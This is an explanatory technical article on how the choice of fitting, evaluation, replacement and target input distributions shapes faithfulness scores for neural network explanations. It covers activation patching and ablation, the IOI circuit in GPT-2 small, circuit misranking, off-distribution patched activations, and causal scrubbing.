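# Choosing the Input Distribution When Scoring the Faithfulness of Neural Network Explanations

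## How an explanation of a network gets a faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. An explanation identifies the parts responsible for some behaviour and describes what each one computes. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network does. To measure it, researchers alter the network in a way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then run the original and altered versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This comparison gives a score, usually averaged over a set of inputs that the researchers chose.

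Most of this work concerns language models built as transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights are fixed after training.

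Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it assigns weights to the positions up to that point and copies information from those with large weights. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution with something else, and the methods below depend on this.

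### Circuits, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. The network's whole computation can be drawn as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, and anyone who proposes one claims that the rest of the graph hardly matters for the task.

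Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons are often no easier to read, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to get around this. It takes an activation vector $h$ and encodes it as a much longer vector $z$ in which almost every entry is zero. From $z$ it decodes an approximation $\hat h$ of the original. In the standard version training minimises

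$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

averaged over activations from a large body of text, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. The entries of $z$ are the features, and people (or other models) label a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active.

A transcoder is structured like an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation instead of re-describing its result. Either can serve as a replacement network, which the researcher splices into the model to check how much of the original behaviour survives. Much of it is often lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an 18-layer transformer in which transcoder outputs replaced every MLP. The top prediction then matched the original model's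 on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a public text corpus. This match rate is also a faithfulness score measured on a particular dataset.

### Activation patching and ablation

The basic intervention is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of finding which parts of a model supply "Rome" as the continuation of "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first picks a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and then proceeds as follows.

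1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the output. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt and save the internal activations. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen component overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Louvre run. Later layers compute from the altered value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

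Repeating the last two steps for each component maps where the model holds the information about the landmark. A large shift means that the component carried something that differs between the two prompts and that later layers used. A null result can mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, or that two components carry the same information and either one is enough. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, uses the first interpretation.

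For this reason, the direction of the copy matters. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example. If component C produces the answer only when A and B are both intact, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising only one does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising identifies both, while noising only one does nothing because the other is still intact.

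The choice of the second prompt matters at least as much. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model represents the language of the text, while patching from the Louvre sentence locates where it represents the landmark. A pair of prompts ending in "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part that selects which attribute to recall. The experiment cannot detect anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that both are statements about a place, so the result of even a single patch depends on the pair of inputs.

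Ablation replaces an activation to remove the information it carries, and its variants differ in where the replacement value comes from. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since zero has no special meaning inside a network and later layers may rely on a component's usual average output as if it were a constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs. Noise ablation adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens and uses the resulting activations. It is sensitive to the amount of noise, because with slightly too little the model still recovers the right answer. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another, specific input, as in the Louvre patch.

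Replacing activations with zeros or noise can push a network into states it would hardly ever reach on ordinary text, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its usual range, but they delete less information. Replacing a head's output with its average over a set of sentences removes only what varies between those sentences, so the researcher has to choose which sentences to average over.

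### The indirect object identification task

Much of the later literature uses an example from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by present standards. At the time, they knew of no larger end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. Researchers still use this example, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines whether sparse features can show when the same model will get a prompt wrong on the same task.

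The task is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", is a plausible wrong answer. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from short lists of common words. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of over 100,000 such prompts.

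In their explanation, the network finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. Different attention heads carry out these steps. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. At the end of the prompt, "S-inhibition heads" read this signal and reduce the next group's attention to "John". That group, the "name mover heads", attends to "Mary" and copies the name into the output. Including some supporting classes, the circuit has 26 heads, each tied to a position in the sentence, which make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes the signal along one connection and leaves a component's other outputs alone.

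"Interpretability in the Wild" tests its circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over a second set of sentences, the ABC distribution. These sentences use the same templates as the IOI sentences but fill the slots with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so no continuation is the correct one. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is duplicated, which is half of the solution. Averaging over ABC sentences removes that information. The paper computes each average within a single template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

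The ABC average keeps the grammar of the template, including the cue that a name should come next, so the 26 heads do not have to compute it. The MLPs also run as normal in the test. Switching off all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so "the circuit" here means 26 heads supported by working MLPs.

### Logit difference recovered

The score compares the logits of the two names. For a model $M$ and a prompt $x$, the logit difference is $M(x)_{\text{IO}}-M(x)_{\text{S}}$, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Write $C(x)$ for the output when ABC averages replace every head outside the circuit. The share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers is then

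$$100\times\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[C(x)_{\text{IO}}-C(x)_{\text{S}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M(x)_{\text{IO}}-M(x)_{\text{S}}\right]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for the full model. The circuit's average differed from that by 0.46, which puts it at 3.10, and $3.10/3.56$ is 87%. In terms of odds, a difference of 3.56 means that the model rates "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John"; at 3.10 the ratio is about 22. A circuit with no preference between the names would score 0%, one that preferred the subject would score below zero, and nothing prevents a score above 100%.

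Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability or accuracy because components add to it roughly linearly, it registers partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged, and it cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally. But it leaves out every other token. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of only 49%, so about half of its probability goes to other tokens, and a circuit could get that half entirely wrong without lowering its score. A measure that compares the two full output distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would detect the error, but it would also pick up much variation unrelated to the task.

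### Plausibility, completeness and minimality

A high faithfulness score is easy to confuse with other good qualities, such as plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. The three-step account of IOI is very plausible because it is what most people would write if asked for a procedure, but that is no evidence that GPT-2 small follows it. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers tend to focus more on how understandable their outputs are than on whether those outputs match the network, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

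Faithfulness can mean reflecting the model's underlying reasoning process or, more loosely, matching its output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, want explanations that reflect the reasoning process, but they and others measure how similar the altered network's output is to the original's. Matching outputs are evidence of a matching process, but the evidence can be weak. Miller et al. treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation is an approximation. They also found that the IOI figure varies considerably with details of the ablation.

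A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either one alone would get a perfect faithfulness score, but an explanation that included only one would be wrong about the model. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to perform similarly after any set $K$ of the circuit's components is removed from both. They found such redundancy in their own model, where knocking out all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over.

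Their circuit passed this test when they chose $K$ at random or removed one class of heads at a time, but it failed when they searched for the most damaging $K$, with gaps of up to 3.09 logits. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the class of heads that lowers the model's preference for the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. That is closer than the 26-head circuit came, so faithfulness alone would rank the smaller circuit higher, even though it leaves out heads that the model demonstrably uses.

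Minimality, conversely, requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. The whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete explanation of itself, but a useless one. For each head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose that head's contribution. With its set removed, each head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference. Many circuit papers don't claim minimality and test only whether the components they list are sufficient. Terminology also varies between papers. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of a behaviour that the identified components account for, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness.

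All three of the IOI paper's criteria use the same two sets of sentences. The prompts come from 15 templates, and the replacement activations come from the same templates filled with three unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda note that any patching result holds only for the prompt distributions used to obtain it, so the 87% score describes GPT-2 small on those sentences. But people who want to explain a network usually care about inputs that don't come from templates, such as the next paragraph of a web page, a user's question, or a prompt written to cause trouble. It is unclear what the 87% shows about those inputs.

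## The input distributions inside one faithfulness score

The IOI circuit's score of 87% depends on two sets of sentences. A reader who relies on that score also has to consider the inputs the researchers used to find the circuit's 26 heads and the inputs the reader's own conclusion is about. Papers often use one dataset for several of these purposes and call it "the task", so readers can easily overlook how many choices went into the score.

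### Four distributions, a metric and an average

The fitting distribution, $D_{\text{fit}}$, consists of the inputs that researchers use to find an explanation. For a circuit, these are the prompts on which they patch one component after another. For a sparse autoencoder, they are the training text and the passages that people read when they label features. The evaluation distribution, $D_{\text{eval}}$, consists of the inputs on which researchers compare the altered network with the original. The replacement distribution, $D_{\text{rep}}$, supplies the activations that overwrite everything outside the circuit. The target distribution, $D_{\text{tgt}}$, consists of the inputs that the conclusion is about, such as the conversations a deployed chatbot will have. The same sentences in different proportions form a different distribution.

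Two further choices are not distributions. The metric $m$ compares the two networks' outputs on a single input. The aggregation rule, Agg, turns all those comparisons into one number, usually with a mean, though a percentile or a maximum is also possible. The score is then

$$F=\underset{x\sim D_{\text{eval}}}{\operatorname{Agg}}\; m\big(M(x),\,C(x;D_{\text{rep}})\big),\qquad C=\operatorname{Find}(D_{\text{fit}}),$$

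where Find is whatever procedure produced the circuit, $M(x)$ is the full network's output, and $C(x;D_{\text{rep}})$ is the output when activations from $D_{\text{rep}}$ replace the rest. In the IOI test, $D_{\text{fit}}$ and $D_{\text{eval}}$ are both IOI sentences, and $D_{\text{rep}}$ is the ABC sentences that share a template with $x$. The metric returns two logit differences for each prompt, and Agg averages each of them and divides. The target distribution does not appear in the formula. Unless it coincides with $D_{\text{eval}}$, a claim about it needs a further argument.

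Separate samples can still come from the same distribution. If someone finds a circuit on 100 IOI sentences and tests it on 100 others, the test can reveal whether the circuit fits only the first 100, but all 200 sentences come from the same 15 templates.

Some recent papers keep these ingredients apart. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a task as a distribution over prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success, and specifies the patching setting separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes the dataset $D$ into its formula for faithfulness:

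$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[m(C,x)-m(\emptyset,x)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[m(M,x)-m(\emptyset,x)\right]}.$$

Here $m(\emptyset,x)$ is the metric after ablating the entire network, so a circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network scores 0. The same $D$ supplies the mean activations, which makes it both $D_{\text{eval}}$ and $D_{\text{rep}}$. If $D$ consisted of IOI sentences, mean ablation would leave in place the information that a name occurs twice, which Wang and colleagues used ABC sentences to remove. $D_{\text{rep}}$ affects the baseline as well as the circuit, so a score can change because the fully ablated network does better or worse at the task.

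### What replacement removes

Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the replacement distribution. Write a component's activation as $a(x)=k+v(x)$, where $k$ is the same for every input in $D_{\text{rep}}$ and $v(x)$ varies. Resampling from another input $x'$ gives $k+v(x')$, and the mean gives $k+\mathbb{E}[v]$. Both pass $k$ on to later layers, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Zero ablation also removes $k$, so a circuit tested with zero ablation has to produce $k$ itself.

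Miller and colleagues show this on a model whose algorithm they know exactly. X-Proportion is a tiny transformer that the Tracr compiler builds from a written program, without training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to the attention head, and the program uses only the position of each character from it. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the model fails without the edge.

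Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC, had earlier counted this edge as part of the true circuit. They tested three discovery algorithms based on resampling, and none fully recovered this "ground truth". When Miller and colleagues instead defined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define an optimal circuit. Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

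Averaging over a broader distribution removes more information from the deleted nodes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero and looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They froze every deleted node at its mean over the whole pretraining distribution. This mean keeps what is common to Python code in general but loses what distinguishes a task's prompts from other code, so the circuit has to supply that information. A task-specific average like the ABC one already supplies much of it, so equal scores under the two kinds of average measure different things.

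Resampling can also add information that favors a wrong answer. In a task where Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, Miller and colleagues found that mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy near the 33% expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model lowered it to 0%, because the second prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. A circuit tested by resampling therefore has to overcome information favoring a specific wrong answer, while a circuit tested by mean ablation only has to work without the information that was removed.

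The same issue came up earlier in research on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. When researchers use Shapley values to explain a prediction, the input's features are the players, and the researchers must decide what value an absent feature takes. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed that popular methods differ because they draw that value from different distributions. In their example, a model recommends hiring every man and ignores how well an applicant lifts. For a man who lifts well, SHAP assigns 0.05 each to sex and lifting, because it draws absent features conditionally on the present ones. KernelSHAP draws them from the input data regardless of the present ones, and assigns 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. A third method, IME, draws them uniformly, and assigns 0.50 to sex and nothing to lifting. Merrick and Taly argued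 that the person asking should choose the reference inputs deliberately. Someone who asks why an essay got a B+, for example, could compare it with essays that got an A−. (Their "reference distribution" is the replacement distribution here.) They also warned that averaging can hide large attributions. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of day had a tiny mean attribution, although its attribution was the largest in over 60% of comparisons with single reference inputs.

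### How far the IOI score moves

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices:

1. the granularity of the graph, such as whole heads or single neurons;
2. the type of component altered: a node, an edge, or an entire path from input to output;
3. the replacement value: zero, noise, a mean or a resampled activation;
4. the token positions, either all of them or only those that the explanation leaves out;
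5. the direction, which is either corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one;
6. the set of components altered, which is either the circuit or everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one of these choices. Some of the choices interact with the input distributions. For instance, restoring clean activations in a corrupted run makes the clean prompts the source of replacement values and the corrupted prompts the input. It also lets clean information leave the circuit through edges that the explanation does not include, which cannot happen when researchers run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit.

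They then varied the test of the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resampling from ABC sentences instead of averaging over them lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, including those where the circuit is supposed to operate, also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as edges at particular positions, so edge ablation at those positions is the closest test of what they proposed. It gave a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

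The evaluation distribution affects the score even within the 15 templates. The circuit scored consistently higher on prompts with names in the order BABA ("John and Mary ... John ... Mary") than in the order ABBA ("Mary and John ... John ... Mary"). The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC sentences in the average. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template. An average over so few sentences probably still reflects their particular names, so the original test used a rough estimate of the ABC distribution's mean.

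The order of averaging and dividing made a large difference too. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives

$$\frac{(2+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2}\approx 67\%.$$

Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives

$$\frac12\left(\frac{2}{4}+\frac{1}{0.5}\right)=\frac{50\%+200\%}{2}=125\%.$$

The circuit falls short in one calculation and overshoots in the other, on the same data. The 67% is also an average of 50% and 200%, but it weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. Averaging first therefore has the same effect as shifting the evaluation distribution towards prompts on which the model is confident. Dividing first weights every prompt equally but is unstable when the model barely prefers one name over the other.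 A prompt with a model difference of 0.01 and a circuit difference of 2 scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

Outliers aside, scores varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, as overshoots and shortfalls partly cancelled out. Miller and colleagues say a good circuit must also have low variance across prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

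Other circuits are just as sensitive. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing Python documentation strings, mainly by taking replacement activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Some papers now repeat their measurements under more than one rule. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main zero-ablation experiments using mean activations over corrupted inputs, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tested fixed sets of attention heads by removing them and by patching them in both directions.

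Faithfulness scores can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how protein language models, which are trained on amino-acid sequences, detect repeated segments. It corrupted the sequences in four ways, searched for a circuit under each, and scored every circuit under the other three. Circuits found by substituting biologically similar amino acids lay largely inside the circuits found with the other corruptions. The choice of corruption affected the circuit's size more than the underlying mechanism. So the replacement distribution may sometimes change only how many supporting components a circuit needs, but researchers have to run this kind of cross-check to find out.

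### When the score ranks the worse circuit higher

A score that shifted equally for every circuit could still help to choose between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score does help with this choice. They took pairs of circuits with the same number of components and scored each circuit on 100 validation prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's output. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For one task, choosing a later year, they counted valid answers instead. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better validation score did worse on the held-out prompts.

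The circuits came from four discovery methods. ACDC removes connections whose replacement hardly affects the output. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, EAP-IG refines that estimate by integrating gradients between two inputs, and Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times on four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, and compared pairs of circuits from the same method. For each kind of replacement, the table gives the share of pairs misranked and the average loss in held-out performance among those pairs, in percentage points.

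| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

These percentages are limited evidence because the held-out measure also uses resampling, with activations from three other prompts for each test prompt, so the "worse" circuit is worse in another artificially altered network. In the resampling column, both measurements use the same kind of replacement, but their prompts differ, and one compares the whole output distribution while the other compares only the answer. In the mean and zero columns, the replacements differ too, so some of the extra misranking is disagreement between two ways of ablating a network.

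Most losses under resampling are also small. With 100 prompts and three replacement draws for each, one changed answer on a task like IOI changes the score by a third of a percentage point, so an average loss of one or two points is three to six answers out of 300. Part of the reason EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling may be that its circuits are so similar in quality. They average 98.07% on IOI and 99.70% on the year task, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

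The problem is worse with zero ablation. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones, without using a discovery method. On the year task, misranking among these circuits rose from 4.4% of pairs under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. The circuit with the higher score lost 25.52 points on average.

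Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run, but they receive altered inputs from outside, and two circuits can react differently to the alteration. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap of at least half a point. They fed the full model's activations back into some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 subsets for each pair. In 96 pairs, some subset corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough in 60 of those pairs.

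This supports their explanation, but 96 out of 100 makes the support look stronger than it is. Fifty attempts give many chances to flip a close ranking by luck, although the held-out prompts filter out some of these flips. At the 5% level, 72 pairs flipped on the validation prompts, and 60 of those stayed flipped on the held-out prompts. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored activations may carry information the circuit could not have computed, and they offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

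### Activations that no input produces

Context distortion can occur even when every replacement comes from a real prompt. Patching can also combine real activations into a state that the network never reaches on any input, which is the same problem that arises with zeros and noise.

It is hard to patch activations without moving them outside their natural distribution. If a layer's activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius $r$, patching the topmost point's vertical coordinate into the rightmost point gives a point $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found experimentally that adding the average difference between two classes,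 substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied subspace patching, which overwrites an activation only along a chosen direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is normally always 0, so the third alone carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values become $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, as if the patch had changed the stored input, but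 the third unit still holds 1. The output changed because the patch used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The circuit of Wang and colleagues gives the MLP in layer 8 no significant role, and patching that whole MLP to reverse the order of the names did not help to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. Patching along the direction it found in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's hidden layer have no effect on its output, and removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions shrank the reduction to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, where the circuit does carry the name-order signal, kept most of its effect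 in the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees determines the output. Patching 5 into 1 along that unit gives 5, but after the removal it gives only 1.8, so the test rejects a correct explanation. They regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information over many units. They also consider the GPT-2 result weak, because the MLP patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. A fall of about 50% in the logit difference could mean that the probability of the right name went from 0.505 to 0.5025, which would not change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing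 that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer.

The objection to the removal test is sound, but we still can't learn about the network's normal computation from the original patch, because the patch worked by setting the second hidden unit to 2, and that unit is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in a network this small, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes the suspect direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

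The correct patch also leaves the natural range, so leaving that range cannot be the whole problem. Overwriting only the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$, and no input produces different values in the first and third units. This does no harm because the first unit has no effect. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent, and they stress that the classification depends on the claim under test. In one of their examples, unit 1 or unit 2 fires on natural inputs of class A, and unit 3 never fires on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input of class B changes the answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two B inputs only unit 3 fires, so the output confirms the hypothesis through a pathway that no natural input uses.

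Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty during the search for a direction. The penalty pulls patched activations towards the average of natural ones that should encode the same information. In a synthetic task, this cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. They say the penalty lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, flags patched activations that are far from those in ordinary runs and labels them pernicious if the patch also had a sizeable effect. But a large effect may also be the real one the researcher was looking for, so the flag is only a reason to investigate.

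Whether a pathway is dormant also depends on the inputs. Makelov and colleagues call a subspace dormant if patching it with values from a given distribution hardly ever changes the output, although some other value would. A direction that is dormant on IOI sentences may carry information in ordinary prose. Grant and colleagues add a context signal to their example and show that the effect of a patch can depend on it. The same patch produces class A when the signal is below 0.75 and an unrelated class C when it is between 0.75 and 1, although the signal alone would not produce C. An evaluation distribution with only weak signals would miss the change to C, and they consider it infeasible to test every context.

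## Causal scrubbing and the hypotheses a dataset cannot tell apart

Scores such as the IOI circuit's 87% test which components a task needs. They don't test the description of what each component does, because everything inside the circuit runs as normal whatever the description. If Wang and colleagues had swapped their descriptions of the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads, the score would have been the same.

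Causal scrubbing, described in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests the descriptions too. If a component represents only whether some number is above 3, its activations on any two inputs with the same answer should be interchangeable. The method makes every such swap that a hypothesis allows, all in one run, and measures how well the network still performs.

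### Turning a hypothesis into swaps

The behaviour to explain is an average, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$, over a dataset $D$. Usually $f$ runs the network and computes its loss against the correct label, so each $x$ includes the label. A hypothesis about this behaviour has three parts:

- a graph $G$ that computes $f$. It can be a rewritten version of the network, for example with one activation split into a sum, as long as the output is the same on every input in $D$;
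- a graph $I$ of steps that a person can understand, which is the interpretation;
- a correspondence $c$ that matches each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$. Where one step feeds into another in $I$, the matching nodes in $G$ must be connected too.

The correspondence specifies only which nodes match, not how an activation encodes a value. Any node of $G$ without a match in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis.

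The algorithm works backwards from the output.

1. Draw a reference input from $D$ and start at the output node.
2. Look at the nodes that feed into the current one. For each of them that has a partner in $I$, draw a new input at random from those on which the partner has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the feeding nodes without partners, draw a single input from the whole of $D$ and use their activations on it.
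4. Make each input from step 2 the reference input for its own node, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every path reaches the network's input.
5. Compute the nodes forwards from these mixed inputs and record $f$ at the output.

The average over many runs is the scrubbed expectation, which should be close to the original average if the hypothesis is right. Here $D$ is both the evaluation and the replacement distribution, but the hypothesis restricts which members of $D$ can supply each activation.

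### A network that compares two numbers with 3

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso et al.) illustrates this with a network whose inputs are three numbers and a label, $(z_1,z_2,z_3,y)$. Under the paper's hypothesis, node A represents whether $z_1>3$ and node B represents whether $z_2>3$. A later node, called the OR node here, represents whether at least one of these conditions holds, and the loss compares its output with $y$. Under the same hypothesis, node C and the input $z_3$ are unimportant.

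Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True). The OR node can take its activation from any input whose first or second number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4, True). To match that input, A needs an input whose first number is above 3, say (6, 1, 2, True), and B needs one whose second number is 3 or less, say (1, 2, 9, False). C can use any input. Since only $z_1$ matters to A under the hypothesis, A keeps the 6, takes its other two numbers from a random input, perhaps 9 and 5, and runs on (6, 9, 5). B runs on a similar mixture with 2 in the middle. If the hypothesis is right, A's output still indicates "above 3", B's still indicates "not above 3", and the OR node still outputs True.

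Now suppose the hypothesis is right but someone proposes the swapped version, in which A tests $z_2$ and B tests $z_1$. Suppose also that each number is above 3 on half of the inputs, independently of the other, and that we treat the whole input as one node, so A and B each run on a complete member of the dataset. Scrubbing chooses A's input by its second number, which leaves the first number random, so A's signal is random. B's is random for the same reason. The OR node then outputs True three quarters of the time whatever the label, and is right on 62.5% of inputs. Shuffling the network's outputs would give the same accuracy, so the swapped hypothesis fails.

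Now suppose the dataset includes only inputs where $z_1$ and $z_2$ fall on the same side of 3. It keeps inputs like (5, 6, 7) and (1, 2, 9) but loses (8, 0, 4). Choosing A's input by its second number now also determines which side of 3 its first number is on. A and B therefore both signal correctly on every run, the network makes no mistakes, and the wrong hypothesis passes perfectly. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because they allow exactly the same swaps.

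The result changes if $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are separate nodes, as in Chan and colleagues' version. Under the wrong hypothesis, $z_1$ is irrelevant to A, so scrubbing takes $z_2$ from the chosen input and $z_1$ from a random one. A may then run on (1, 6, 7), which is not in the altered dataset. The signals from A and B become random again and accuracy falls to 50%, while the correct hypothesis still scores 100%.

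So scrubbing can separate the two hypotheses, but only by running parts of the network on inputs outside the dataset. In effect, this replaces the dataset with a broader one in which the numbers vary independently. That is harmless in a toy network. But if the nodes are the words of a sentence, drawing each word from a different document produces gibberish, and a failure on gibberish may have little to do with how the network handles ordinary text.

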